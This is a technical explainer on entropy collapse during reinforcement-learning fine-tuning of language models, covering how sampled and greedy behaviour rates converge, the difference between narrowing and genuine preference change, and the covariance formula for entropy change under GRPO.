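# Entropy collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and the convergence of sampled and greedy behaviour rates

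## Sampling, greedy decoding and the rate of a behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model generates answers, a program or a person scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model's output often becomes less varied as a result. Researchers call this entropy collapse when the variety falls quickly to almost nothing. The model then gives nearly the same answers whether it draws each word at random from its own probabilities or always takes the most probable word. A behaviour that used to appear in some of the randomly sampled answers now appears in nearly all of them or nearly none.

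Suppose that on one arithmetic problem a model goes back over its working in 60% of its samples before reinforcement learning and in 98% afterwards. Training may have taught the model to check its work, or it may only have made the model less random, which would also raise the rate because checking was already the more common choice. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how a model picks its words and what a percentage like 60% measures.

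### From logits to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The result is a probability distribution over next tokens, given the text so far. Because the model produces such distributions, it is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

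Logits affect the sampling probabilities only through the gaps between them. Suppose a model has finished its arithmetic and has two options, "Wait", which starts a check, and "So", which leads straight to the answer. If their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of "Wait". "Wait" remains the more likely option at every temperature, but its probability changes. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 1.5 squared, and "Wait" rises to 69%. At temperature 2 it falls to 55%. At temperature 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model starts a check 98% of the time without any further training.

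In greedy decoding, the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero, the model always takes the most probable next token. In principle, the same prompt then always gives the same output, but *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found some inconsistencies at temperature zero. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) attributes such inconsistencies to floating-point effects on graphics processors. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then differ.

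Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable whole answer. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three endings can follow A, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only one can follow B. Greedy decoding picks A and then its most probable ending, which gives an answer with probability 0.24, although the B answer has probability 0.40. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that finding the most probable whole answer is computationally intractable in the worst case, and they treat greedy decoding and low temperatures as rough token-level substitutes.

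The substitute can even move an answer's probability in the wrong direction. Setting the temperature to 0.5 at every token cuts the probability of the B answer from 40% to 31%. Applying the same temperature to whole answers, by squaring the four answer probabilities and rescaling them, raises it to 57%. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) stress in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that the two operations differ. So anyone who claims that a model "already preferred" something has to specify whether they mean tokens or whole answers.

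### Two rates for one behaviour

The sampled rate of a behaviour is the share of outputs, sampled at a stated temperature, that show it. This rate is meaningful even for a single prompt. For example, *F-GRPO* (2026) defines a prompt's success probability as the chance that one answer drawn from the policy is correct, which is the sampled rate of correctness on that prompt. The greedy rate is the share of prompts whose greedy output shows the behaviour. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, which either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so a percentage is meaningful only over a set of prompts.

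The sampled rate is how often a user can expect to see the behaviour when outputs are sampled. The greedy rate is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears when the model always picks its most likely next token. For example, a single token might decide whether a model checks its work on each of ten prompts. If the chance of checking is 60% on every prompt, the sampled rate is 60% and the greedy rate is 100%. If the chance is 40% on every prompt, the sampled rate is 40% and the greedy rate is zero. If the model always checks on six prompts and never on the other four, both rates are 60%.

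Prompts that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails are common, or at least were in older models. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) ran Llama-2 7B 32 times on each of its test cases at temperature 0.9. The model failed 266 cases every time, passed 224 every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 1,205. With greedy decoding, it would always pass or always fail each of those 1,205 cases.

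The greedy output can also disagree with the majority of samples. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a school arithmetic question about karate lessons that Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered correctly under greedy decoding but wrongly in 89% of 128 random samples. Among the wrong samples printed in the paper, one gives 16 missed classes, another 9 and another 1. When errors are spread over many answers, the greedy output can be right even though most samples are wrong.

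A sampled rate is hard to interpret without its temperature. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tests whether models can write out tree-shaped expressions and then recover them, reports that Phi-4's accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. The number of samples also matters. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that benchmark scores of the same reasoning model differed by more than 3 points between runs with 16 or fewer samples per question, and by around 1 point with 64. The noise is larger on a single prompt because it isn't averaged across questions. With 64 samples, the estimate of a true rate of 60% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 98% but not from 65%.

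### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. For the choice between "Wait" at 0.6 and "So" at 0.4, the sum is 0.31 + 0.37, or 0.67 nats. An even split would give 0.69, the maximum for two options. After training, at 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is about 0.10. If the model were certain it would be zero.

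Entropy does not depend on which option becomes dominant. It would have fallen by the same amount at that token if the rate of checking had gone from 60% to 2%.

Policy entropy is the average of this token-level entropy over the model's own outputs:

H(π) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ Hₜ ]

where y is a sampled answer, |y| its length in tokens, and Hₜ the entropy at position t. This is the version in Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, who average within each answer first. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, pool the tokens of all answers to a question, so long answers weigh more. The two conventions can give somewhat different numbers for the same model, and the temperature inside the softmax changes the number as well.

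Entropy is also spread very unevenly across tokens, which the average does not show. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice. The most uncertain tokens were words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", at points where the reasoning could change direction. The least uncertain were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. Policy entropy is therefore an average mostly over tokens that were nearly certain, but whether a model checks its work depends on the few that were not. One of those few can become nearly certain with little change in the average.

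### One step of reinforcement learning

Most measurements of entropy collapse come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right. This works for mathematics and code, where correctness can often be checked automatically (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). These studies often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

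A GRPO step begins with sampling. For each question the current policy writes a group of answers; in the training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a widely copied reasoning model, there were 16 per question, at temperature 1, and 32 questions per step. A program then compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Next the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer, which says how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

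Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

With 10 right answers out of 16, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. With 15 right out of 16 the figures are +0.26 and −3.87, so a success counts for less as it becomes routine and a lone failure counts for a great deal. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and, as *DAPO* (2025) points out, the question contributes nothing to the update. (*DAPO*, a later variant of GRPO, gives −1 in place of 0 for a wrong answer. The advantages come out the same, because the formula divides out the scale.)

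In the last step, the algorithm updates the model's parameters so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable in their context, and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage become less probable. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, and some versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The loop then repeats with new samples from the updated policy. Entropy tends to fall over many rounds, largely because most of the tokens that the loop samples and rewards were already probable.

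For the model that checks its arithmetic, the program grades only the final answer, so checking earns no reward of its own. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. "Wait" therefore becomes more probable to the extent that it appears in answers that score above their group's average. It may appear in them because checking catches errors, or because most of the answers contained it anyway. Training uses only random samples, so the greedy output plays no special part in it.

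### Narrowing, preference change and new behaviour

The comparison is always with the base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning in question, even if it has already had other training. Three things can raise the rate of a behaviour above the base model's rate.

Narrowing is the concentration of probability on options the model already preferred, meaning those that were already more probable, with their order unchanged. If "Wait" and "So" are the only options, the rise in "Wait" from 60% to 98% is narrowing, because "Wait" was more probable before training and still is. In a preference change, training alters which of the options the model could already produce is most probable. A rise in "Wait" from 30% to 98% would be a preference change, because "So" started at 70%. New behaviour is behaviour the base model practically never produced. Here, "learning" means preference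 change or new behaviour, as opposed to narrowing. This is only a naming convention, and the step from 60% to 98% may matter a good deal to someone who relies on the model to check its work.

Mittal and colleagues compare narrowing with reward training using formulas for the probabilities of whole answers. They describe narrowing as raising every answer's probability p to a power α greater than 1 and rescaling, which increases large probabilities relative to small ones but keeps the answers in the same order. Training on a reward r, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the base model, would ideally end with probabilities proportional to p · exp(r/β). Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and a right one 0.4, with a reward of 1 for being right and β equal to 1. Reward training would raise the right answer to 0.64, making it the more likely of the two, which narrowing could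 not do for any α.

The same expression shows why the difference between preference change and new behaviour is one of degree. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but softmax never gives exactly zero. With β at 0.05, a correct answer that starts at one in a million ends above 99% at the ideal end point if all the others are wrong. But an actual run must sample an answer before it can reward it, and 16 draws per question will almost never include a one-in-a-million answer. Measurement is limited in a similar way, since a behaviour that does not appear in 1,000 samples may still have a rate of up to about 0.3%.

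A behaviour with a low sampled rate may already be the model's most likely option. A behaviour at 30% ranks first if its seven competitors have 10% each, and a rise from there to 98% is also narrowing, because the top option stays the same. The sampled rate alone does not show how the options rank, and the base model's greedy output is the easiest evidence to obtain about that.

Papers often use "sharpening" to cover both narrowing and preference change, which causes confusion. Mittal and colleagues use "distribution sharpening" only for making a model more confident in what it already prefers. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a broader "sharpening view", in which training refines and reweights correct answers that the base model could already give, and contrasts it with a "discovery" view, in which new reasoning patterns appear.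 Reweighting in favour of correct answers can change the model's preference, for example by moving a correct answer from third most likely to first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) suggested something similar, attributing the gains from reinforcement learning to boosting correct responses that were already among the model's top candidates.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) uses "sharpens" in the broad sense when it says "RL sharpens. It does not expand", after a small test on 30 problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The test counted the problems that each model could solve at least once in many attempts. This kind of count can distinguish new behaviour from the rest, but not narrowing from preference change, because a problem counts as solved whether the correct answer was the base model's first choice or its third.

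## How narrowing alone pulls the sampled rate toward the greedy rate

Narrowing can raise or lower the sampled rate of a behaviour by tens of percentage points without changing the order of a model's options. The size and direction of the change depend on how probable the behaviour was on each prompt before training. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

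### A choice between two options

Suppose a single token decides whether the behaviour appears, as with "Wait" and "So", and let p be the probability that it appears. The log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a behaviour with probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), are zero for an even split, positive when the behaviour is the more likely option and negative when it is the less likely one. For p = 0.6 they are 0.41, and for p = 0.4 they are −0.41.

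The simplest model of narrowing is the power rule from earlier, here with an exponent a greater than 1. With two options, it turns the odds p / (1 − p) into (p / (1 − p))^a. Taking logarithms turns the power into a factor, so the new log-odds are a·L, and the new probability is

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·L))

Starting from p = 0.6, the probability rises to 0.69 at a = 2, 0.88 at a = 5 and 0.98 at a = 10. Starting from p = 0.4, it falls to 0.31, 0.12 and 0.02 at the same values of a. Multiplying the log-odds by a positive a doesn't change their sign, so the behaviour's probability can approach 0 or 1 without crossing 0.5.

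Multiplying every logit gap by a has the same effect as sampling at temperature T, with a = 1/T. Sampling at temperature 0.1 narrows the distribution without changing the model's logits, while training widens the gaps in the logits themselves, so the model produces the narrowed distribution at temperature 1. If training had multiplied every gap by exactly 10 and done nothing else, sampling at temperature 10 would bring the old distribution back.

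Training need not follow this rule exactly, but the rule describes what a model would look like if training lowered its entropy and changed as little else as possible. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one made by raising the original probabilities to a power is the closest to the original. They also briefly prove that, for a single choice with any number of options, entropy falls steadily as the exponent a grows. They trace the method to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 fitted such an exponent to test whether the probabilities from a yes-or-no classifier were well calibrated.

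The same factor has very different effects on different prompts. To reach 98%, a behaviour that starts at 90% needs a factor of only 1.8, one that starts at 60% needs 9.6, and one that starts at 51% needs about 97. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, who apply powers to the probabilities of whole texts, give a formula for the size of the change when a is only slightly above 1:

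D ≈ ½ (a − 1)² · Var(ln p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and the variance is of the log-probabilities under the original distribution. A small increase in *a* produces a D eleven times as large for a 90/10 choice as for a 60/40 choice, and near-ties settle last.

### Averages over many prompts

Suppose a benchmark reports the average over 100 prompts. The behaviour has probability 0.6 on 70 of them and 0.4 on the other 30, so the sampled rate is 54% and the greedy rate is 70%. Suppose narrowing then multiplies the log-odds on every prompt by the same factor.

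| Factor a | Prompt at 60% | Prompt at 40% | 70 prompts at 60%, 30 at 40% | 30 prompts at 60%, 70 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before) | 60% | 40% | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 58% | 42% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 69% | 31% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

In the first mixture, the sampled rate rises from 54% to 69%, approaching the greedy rate, which stays at 70% because the model's most likely option doesn't change on any prompt. With the proportions reversed, the same narrowing lowers the sampled rate from 46% to 31%. Someone who saw only the sampled rates might conclude that training had taught the behaviour in the first case and suppressed it in the second.

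The gap between the two averages is the net result of two opposing effects. Before narrowing in the first mixture, the 70 prompts that favour the behaviour lower the sampled rate by 28 points relative to the greedy rate, and the other 30 raise it by 12, leaving a gap of 16. With 50 prompts of each kind, the two effects cancel exactly, and both rates are 50% at every value of a. Equal sampled and greedy rates therefore do not prove that a model has narrowed. Testing for narrowing requires comparing the rates prompt by prompt.

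The average sampled rate can also move away from the greedy rate at first, even though the probability on each prompt moves in only one direction. Suppose the behaviour has probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.48 on the other half. The sampled rate is 69% and the greedy rate is 50%. At a = 2 the sampled rate has risen to 72%, because the probability has risen quickly on the first half and barely fallen on the second. The sampled rate then drops to 65% at a = 10 and 51% at a = 50, as the probability on the second half falls toward zero.

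### Several options that lead to the same behaviour

The two-option formula assumes that one token shows the behaviour and the other does not. With a real vocabulary, a model can show the same behaviour in several ways. For example, it might split its probability between beginning a check with "Wait" and beginning it with "Let me verify".

Suppose the first token is "So" with probability 0.4, or one of two other tokens with probability 0.3 each. "So" leads straight to the answer, and the other two lead to a check. The sampled rate of checking is 60%, but the greedy rate on this prompt is zero because greedy decoding always picks "So", the most probable token. Greedy decoding can therefore produce a different behaviour from the one most samples show.

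Raising the three probabilities to a power and rescaling them gives

checking rate = 2 · 0.3^a / (0.4^a + 2 · 0.3^a)

The checking rate falls to 53% at a = 2, 32% at a = 5 and 10% at a = 10. This is narrowing, because the order of the tokens has not changed, but checking has gone from a majority of samples to a small minority. Its log-odds have gone from +0.41 to −2.2. With only two options, a positive factor could not change the sign of the log-odds. A behaviour's rate can therefore cross 50% during training without a change in preference. To establish that the preference changed, an investigator has to look at the options separately or know that only two of them matter.

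Narrowing can also raise the sampled rate. The behaviour from earlier, which has a probability of 30% against seven alternatives at 10% each, rises to 56% at a = 2 and to 97% at a = 5.

Yang and colleagues describe the same problem for whole solutions to a question. In their example, three different lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, but one wrong line is more probable than any of the three. Before narrowing, the correct answer wins a majority vote among samples because the three add up. Narrowing applies to each line of reasoning before the votes are counted, so it favours the wrong one and can flip the vote. Voting over samples narrowed in this way scored lower than voting over ordinary samples in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark they tried.

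Narrowing can therefore make a language model more likely to give an answer that appears in only a minority of its samples. Whether this happens on a given prompt depends on how the probability of each answer is divided among the ways of reaching it, which cannot be determined from the sampled rate or the greedy output.

### Outputs of a thousand tokens

So far one token has settled everything. A reasoning model writes thousands, and small uncertainties add up. Suppose that at every position along a greedy output of 1,000 tokens, the chosen token has a probability of 0.999. The chance that a random sample reproduces the whole text is

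0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So 63% of the samples differ from the greedy text somewhere, even though the model gives the greedy token nearly all of the probability at each step. If every position has just one alternative token, the entropy along this path is about 0.008 nats per token, which most people would call collapsed.

A sampled text that departs from the greedy text affects the sampled rate only if the departure changes whether the behaviour appears. Many departures will swap one word for a synonym and reach the same answer. If the greedy text shows the behaviour and 95% of the departing texts also show it, the sampled rate on this prompt is 97%, close to the greedy result of 100%. If only 40% of the departing texts show it, the sampled rate is 62%. The entropy along the greedy path is the same in both cases. Sampled and greedy outcomes can therefore agree closely even when the texts differ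 most of the time, and low entropy along the greedy path does not guarantee that the outcomes agree.

Narrowing limits how far the sampled and greedy rates can differ once the complete greedy text becomes probable. Let g be the probability that a sample reproduces the greedy text exactly. If the greedy text shows the behaviour, the sampled rate on that prompt is at least g. If it does not, the sampled rate is at most 1 − g. Over a set of prompts, the two rates can therefore differ by no more than the average of 1 − g. In the 1,000-token example, they can still differ by up to 63 points, so the limit is almost no restriction.

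Narrowing at every token tightens the limit quickly. Doubling the log-odds at each position raises the token probability from 0.999 to 0.999999, and the chance of reproducing the whole text from 37% to 99.9%. As a grows, the probability of the top token approaches 1 at every position without an exact tie. Because the text has finitely many positions, g also approaches 1. The sampled rate on each prompt then approaches 100% if the greedy output shows the behaviour and zero if it doesn't, so the average approaches the greedy rate. In the plurality example, the checking rate moves from 60% towards zero.

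### When greedy decoding finds the most probable text

The greedy output may not be the model's most probable text. In the earlier example, one answer had a probability of 0.40, while the greedy answer had a probability of 0.24. Huang and colleagues derive a condition under which the greedy output is the most probable one, as part of a theory of self-improvement in which a model trains on a score computed from its own probabilities, without outside feedback.

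The score they analyse most closely is the log-probability that the base model gives to a whole response. They call a trained model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the base model's most probable response. For instance, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, sampling would return that response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

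Training on this score leads back to powers. If the reward r is ln p, the earlier formula for reward training with a penalty of weight β becomes

p · exp((ln p)/β) = p^(1 + 1/β)

A β of 1 squares the probability of every response, and a β of 1/9 raises it to the tenth power. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability goes to the most probable response. A reward that carries no outside information about right and wrong therefore produces pure narrowing over whole responses, at least at the ideal end point. Near-ties are also difficult here, because training must optimise the reward very precisely to separate two top responses that are almost equally probable. The guarantees Huang and colleagues prove for this kind of training assume a minimum margin between the two.

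Their Proposition 3.1 states that greedy decoding is certain to find a model's most probable response if that response has a probability above one half. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. No factor exceeds 1, so the product cannot exceed any of its factors. If the product is above one half, every factor must be too. Each token in the response is therefore more probable than any alternative at its position, so greedy decoding picks the first token, then the second, and so on to the end.

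One half is the lowest threshold above which a response is guaranteed to be the greedy output. Suppose one response begins with X and has a probability of 0.49, while two responses begin with Y and have a probability of 0.255 each. The response that begins with X is by far the most probable, but greedy decoding still starts with Y, because Y's total probability is 0.51, and it cannot go back. The same construction works for any probability below one half, as long as enough endings share the rest. At exactly one half, the two first tokens tie, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

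Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable text if that text has a probability above one half, but it can also succeed when the probability is lower. The greedy text of 1,000 tokens had a probability of only 0.37, but any other text must include at least one token with a probability of 0.001 or less, so its total probability can't exceed 0.001. The greedy text is therefore still the most probable one.

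When one text has a probability above one half, most samples show its behaviour, so the conflict between plurality and majority also disappears. Below one half, even the most probable text may show a minority behaviour, as "So" did with a probability of 0.4. Huang and colleagues also consider a score that avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all responses with the same final answer. If the two kinds of check counted as one answer, training to maximise this score would make the model more certain and raise checking from 60% toward 100%. From the same starting distribution, maximising the log-probability of single responses would also make the model more certain, but it would lower checking toward zero.

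### Narrowing tokens and narrowing whole texts

As the earlier example with answers A and B showed, lowering the temperature at each token differs from raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain why in their Proposition 1. The probability that a text begins with a certain token is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. Lowering the temperature at that token raises this sum to a power:

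token-level weight = (Σ p(text))^a

Narrowing whole texts raises each probability to the power first and adds them up afterwards:

text-level weight = Σ p(text)^a

Both sums run over all texts that begin with the token. When only one text does, the two weights are equal. When several texts share the probability, the second weight is smaller, and more even sharing makes it smaller still. Compared with text-level narrowing, token-level narrowing therefore shifts weight toward tokens with many mediocre continuations and away from tokens with a single good one.

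Karan and Du illustrate this with texts of two tokens. One text begins with X and has a probability of 0.40, and two begin with Y and have a probability of 0.25 each. The probabilities printed in the paper add up to 0.9, but rescaling them to add up to 1 does not affect the comparison, and a sample then begins with X 44% of the time. With a = 2, the token-level weights are 0.40² = 0.16 for X and 0.50² = 0.25 for Y, so the share of X falls to 39%. The text-level weights are 0.40² = 0.16 for X and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for Y, so the share of X rises to 56%.

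Token-level temperature leaves out a correction factor that depends on what can follow each token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) writes the text-level rule as the token-level rule multiplied by this factor. To calculate a token's factor, raise the probability of each possible completion after it to the power a, then add the results. X has one completion, which is certain, so its factor is 1. Y has two at 50% each, so its factor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Computing the factor exactly is infeasible for texts of realistic length because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

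The two methods can still agree in special cases. After raising next-token probabilities to a power, the software divides them by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the methods match only if the product of these sums along a text is the same for every text. In the example, the product for the text that begins with X is twice the product for each text that begins with Y.

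A behaviour's rate can move in opposite directions depending on whether narrowing is applied to individual tokens or to whole texts. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) imagine a language model choosing among three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of 0.3, while irrelevant answers share the remaining 0.1. The two tapping actions begin with the same token, which therefore has a probability of 0.6. As the token temperature falls, the probability of "tap" rises toward 1 and that of "close door" drops toward zero. Narrowing whole texts removes the irrelevant answers and raises each action's probability to one third. Shih and colleagues call token-level temperature "myopic" for this reason.

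Token-level narrowing keeps the top token in place at every position, so it can never change the greedy output. That is why the greedy rate stayed at 70% in the example with 100 prompts. Text-level narrowing can change the greedy output, even though it keeps whole texts in the same order of probability. If X is the token that begins the behaviour in Karan and Du's example, the base model's greedy output does not show the behaviour, because Y is the more likely first token. After the text probabilities are squared, X leads with 56% and the greedy output does show it. This change counts as narrowing at the text level but as a preference change at the token level. Reinforcement learning may not match either rule exactly, because it scores whole answers but adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens.

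When outputs have more than one token, narrowing the next-token distributions can raise policy entropy. Mattei and Loureiro challenge the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's text more diverse, and a small example shows how the claim can fail. Suppose the first token is either X, with probability 0.4, followed by one fixed ending, or Y, with probability 0.6, followed by any of 100 equally likely endings. Token-level narrowing with a = 10 reduces the entropy of the first choice from 0.67 to 0.09 nats, but it also raises the share of samples that begin with Y from 60% to 98%, so more of them reach the choice among 100 endings. Averaged over both tokens, policy entropy rises from 1.7 to 2.3 nats, although no next-token distribution has become more spread out. If the 100 endings were only almost equally likely, a large enough factor would put nearly all the probability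 on one of them, and policy entropy would fall toward zero.

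## Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Entropy falls during RLVR because training mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely, even though the reward does not directly favour less random output. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the change in entropy over one training step.

### The covariance formula

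At one position in a text, let pₐ be the probability of option a, and let Δzₐ be the change in its logit during the step. The change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln pₐ, Δzₐ)

The covariance weights each option by its current probability. When the logits of likely options rise relative to those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

The proof, which Cui and colleagues adapt from a 2025 online post by Jiacai Liu, is short. For small changes, the softmax function gives

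Δpₐ ≈ pₐ (Δzₐ − m)

where m is the average logit change, weighted by probability. An option therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Differentiating the entropy formula gives

ΔH ≈ −Σₐ (ln pₐ + 1) Δpₐ

The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. Substituting the expression for Δpₐ leaves −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ (Δzₐ − m), which is minus the covariance.

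The power rule, which narrows a distribution by raising every probability to the power 1 + c with c > 0, is a special case. It adds c · ln pₐ to each logit, so the covariance between the logit changes and ln p is c times the variance of ln p, which is never negative. Reinforcement learning can change the logits in any pattern, and a small update lowers entropy when the changes have a positive covariance with ln p.

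The training algorithm determines the logit changes. With the ordinary policy gradient, which GRPO builds on, an option's logit changes by η · pₐ · Aₐ, where η is the learning rate and Aₐ is the advantage of choosing that option. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the output distribution, and this removes the factor pₐ. The two versions of the formula are

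ordinary: ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln pₐ, pₐ · Aₐ)

natural: ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln pₐ, Aₐ)

Developers rarely train language models with the natural gradient because it requires so much computation. Cui and colleagues still use it to measure the contribution of individual tokens, arguing that common algorithms limit their updates in a similar way.

Both versions assume a "tabular softmax" policy, in which every option in every context has its own logit, which training can change without affecting any other. A neural network shares its parameters across contexts, so an update to one token also changes others. The formulas are also first-order approximations, which hold only for small steps. Finally, they treat the mix of contexts the model visits as fixed, so they leave out the effect in the earlier example with 100 endings, where policy entropy rose because more samples reached an uncertain choice.

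### Rewarding a favourite and rewarding a rare option

Suppose a model has three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. If the reward is 1 for one option k and 0 for the others, the natural-gradient covariance simplifies to pₖ (ln pₖ + H). For the first option this is 0.7 × (−0.36 + 0.80), or about 0.31.

| Rewarded option | Covariance, natural gradient | Covariance, ordinary gradient | Entropy at first |
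|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | +0.31 | +0.10 | falls |
| Second (0.2) | −0.16 | −0.07 | rises |
| Third (0.1) | −0.15 | −0.03 | rises |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one natural-gradient step that rewards the first option lowers entropy by about 0.031 nats, while one that rewards the third raises it by about 0.015 nats. The ordinary gradient changes entropy in the same direction in each case, but its extra factor pₐ makes learning about rare options especially slow.

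If training keeps rewarding the third option, entropy rises only temporarily. Under the natural gradient, it peaks at 0.99 nats when the third option reaches 37%. The option becomes the most probable at 44%. Entropy is back at its starting value of 0.80 nats when the option reaches 68%, then falls toward zero. If training rewards the first option instead, entropy falls from the first step. The early part of the curve distinguishes reinforcing a favourite from promoting a rare option, but the final level does not, because both runs end with almost no entropy.

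A rise in entropy at the token that decides a behaviour therefore suggests that training is promoting something the model seldom chose. A fall from the start is weaker evidence of narrowing, because the model's preference can change without an early rise. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 and training rewards the second option, the covariance is slightly positive, about 0.03. Entropy then falls from the start, even though the second option soon overtakes the first. Policy entropy is an average over many tokens, so it would hardly show a rise at one of them.

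### Measurements of the covariance

To test the ordinary-gradient formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with one update per batch of samples and no clipping. They treated each whole answer as one action, divided its log-probability by its length, computed the covariance within each group of answers to the same question, and averaged over the batch. The covariance was large at first, when entropy was falling fast. It later settled at a lower but still positive level, and entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy questions than on hard ones.

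The difference between easy and hard questions helps explain the fall in entropy. On an easy question, the model's most likely answers tend to be right, so rewarding correctness mostly reinforces answers that were already probable. On a hard question, high probability is a poorer guide to correctness, and the covariance is smaller.

The paper's abstract claims that the covariance and the entropy changes "matched exactly", but the evidence is two similarly shaped curves from one model. The test also departs from the theorem as proved by dividing by length and treating whole answers as actions. It supports the direction of the effect and its rough course over training, but doesn't show that the formula is precise.

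Hao and colleagues found that the covariance method does badly on individual tokens. They compared its predictions with actual entropy changes during GRPO training of three Qwen models. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the method ordered the changes perfectly, was between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. They attribute the poor result to the method's assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch, which is rarely true. This problem comes from how Cui and colleagues estimate single-token contributions, by subtracting averages taken over the whole batch. The theorem itself uses a covariance over the options at one position.

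That weakness also affects what is otherwise a striking result. Cui and colleagues computed each token's contribution to the covariance at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Tokens with the highest values | Mean value |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All tokens | 0.003 |

A few tokens have values more than a thousand times the average, but the average is so small partly because positive and negative values nearly cancel. If the upper half averages 0.152 and all tokens average 0.003, the lower half must average about −0.146. The overall fall in entropy is therefore the small difference between two much larger opposing effects, and a slight change in either could alter its speed or direction.

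Cui and colleagues restrained the updates on between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 tokens, chosen for their high covariance, and this changed the whole entropy curve. The result supports the claim that a small number of tokens have a large effect on entropy, even if the estimator is flawed.

### What one sampled token does

In GRPO, only the tokens that the model actually sampled have an advantage, so the covariance over all options can't be computed directly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from a single token instead. If training changes the logit of token k by a small amount ε and leaves the other logits alone, then

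ΔH ≈ −ε · pₖ (H + ln pₖ)

The term pₖ (H + ln pₖ), which they call Sₖ, appears in the natural-gradient column of the earlier table. It changes sign where pₖ equals exp(−H). At an entropy of 0.80 nats, this threshold is 0.45, so rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above 0.45 and raises entropy if it is below. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect. The most probable token can never be below the threshold, so rewarding it never raises entropy in this approximation.

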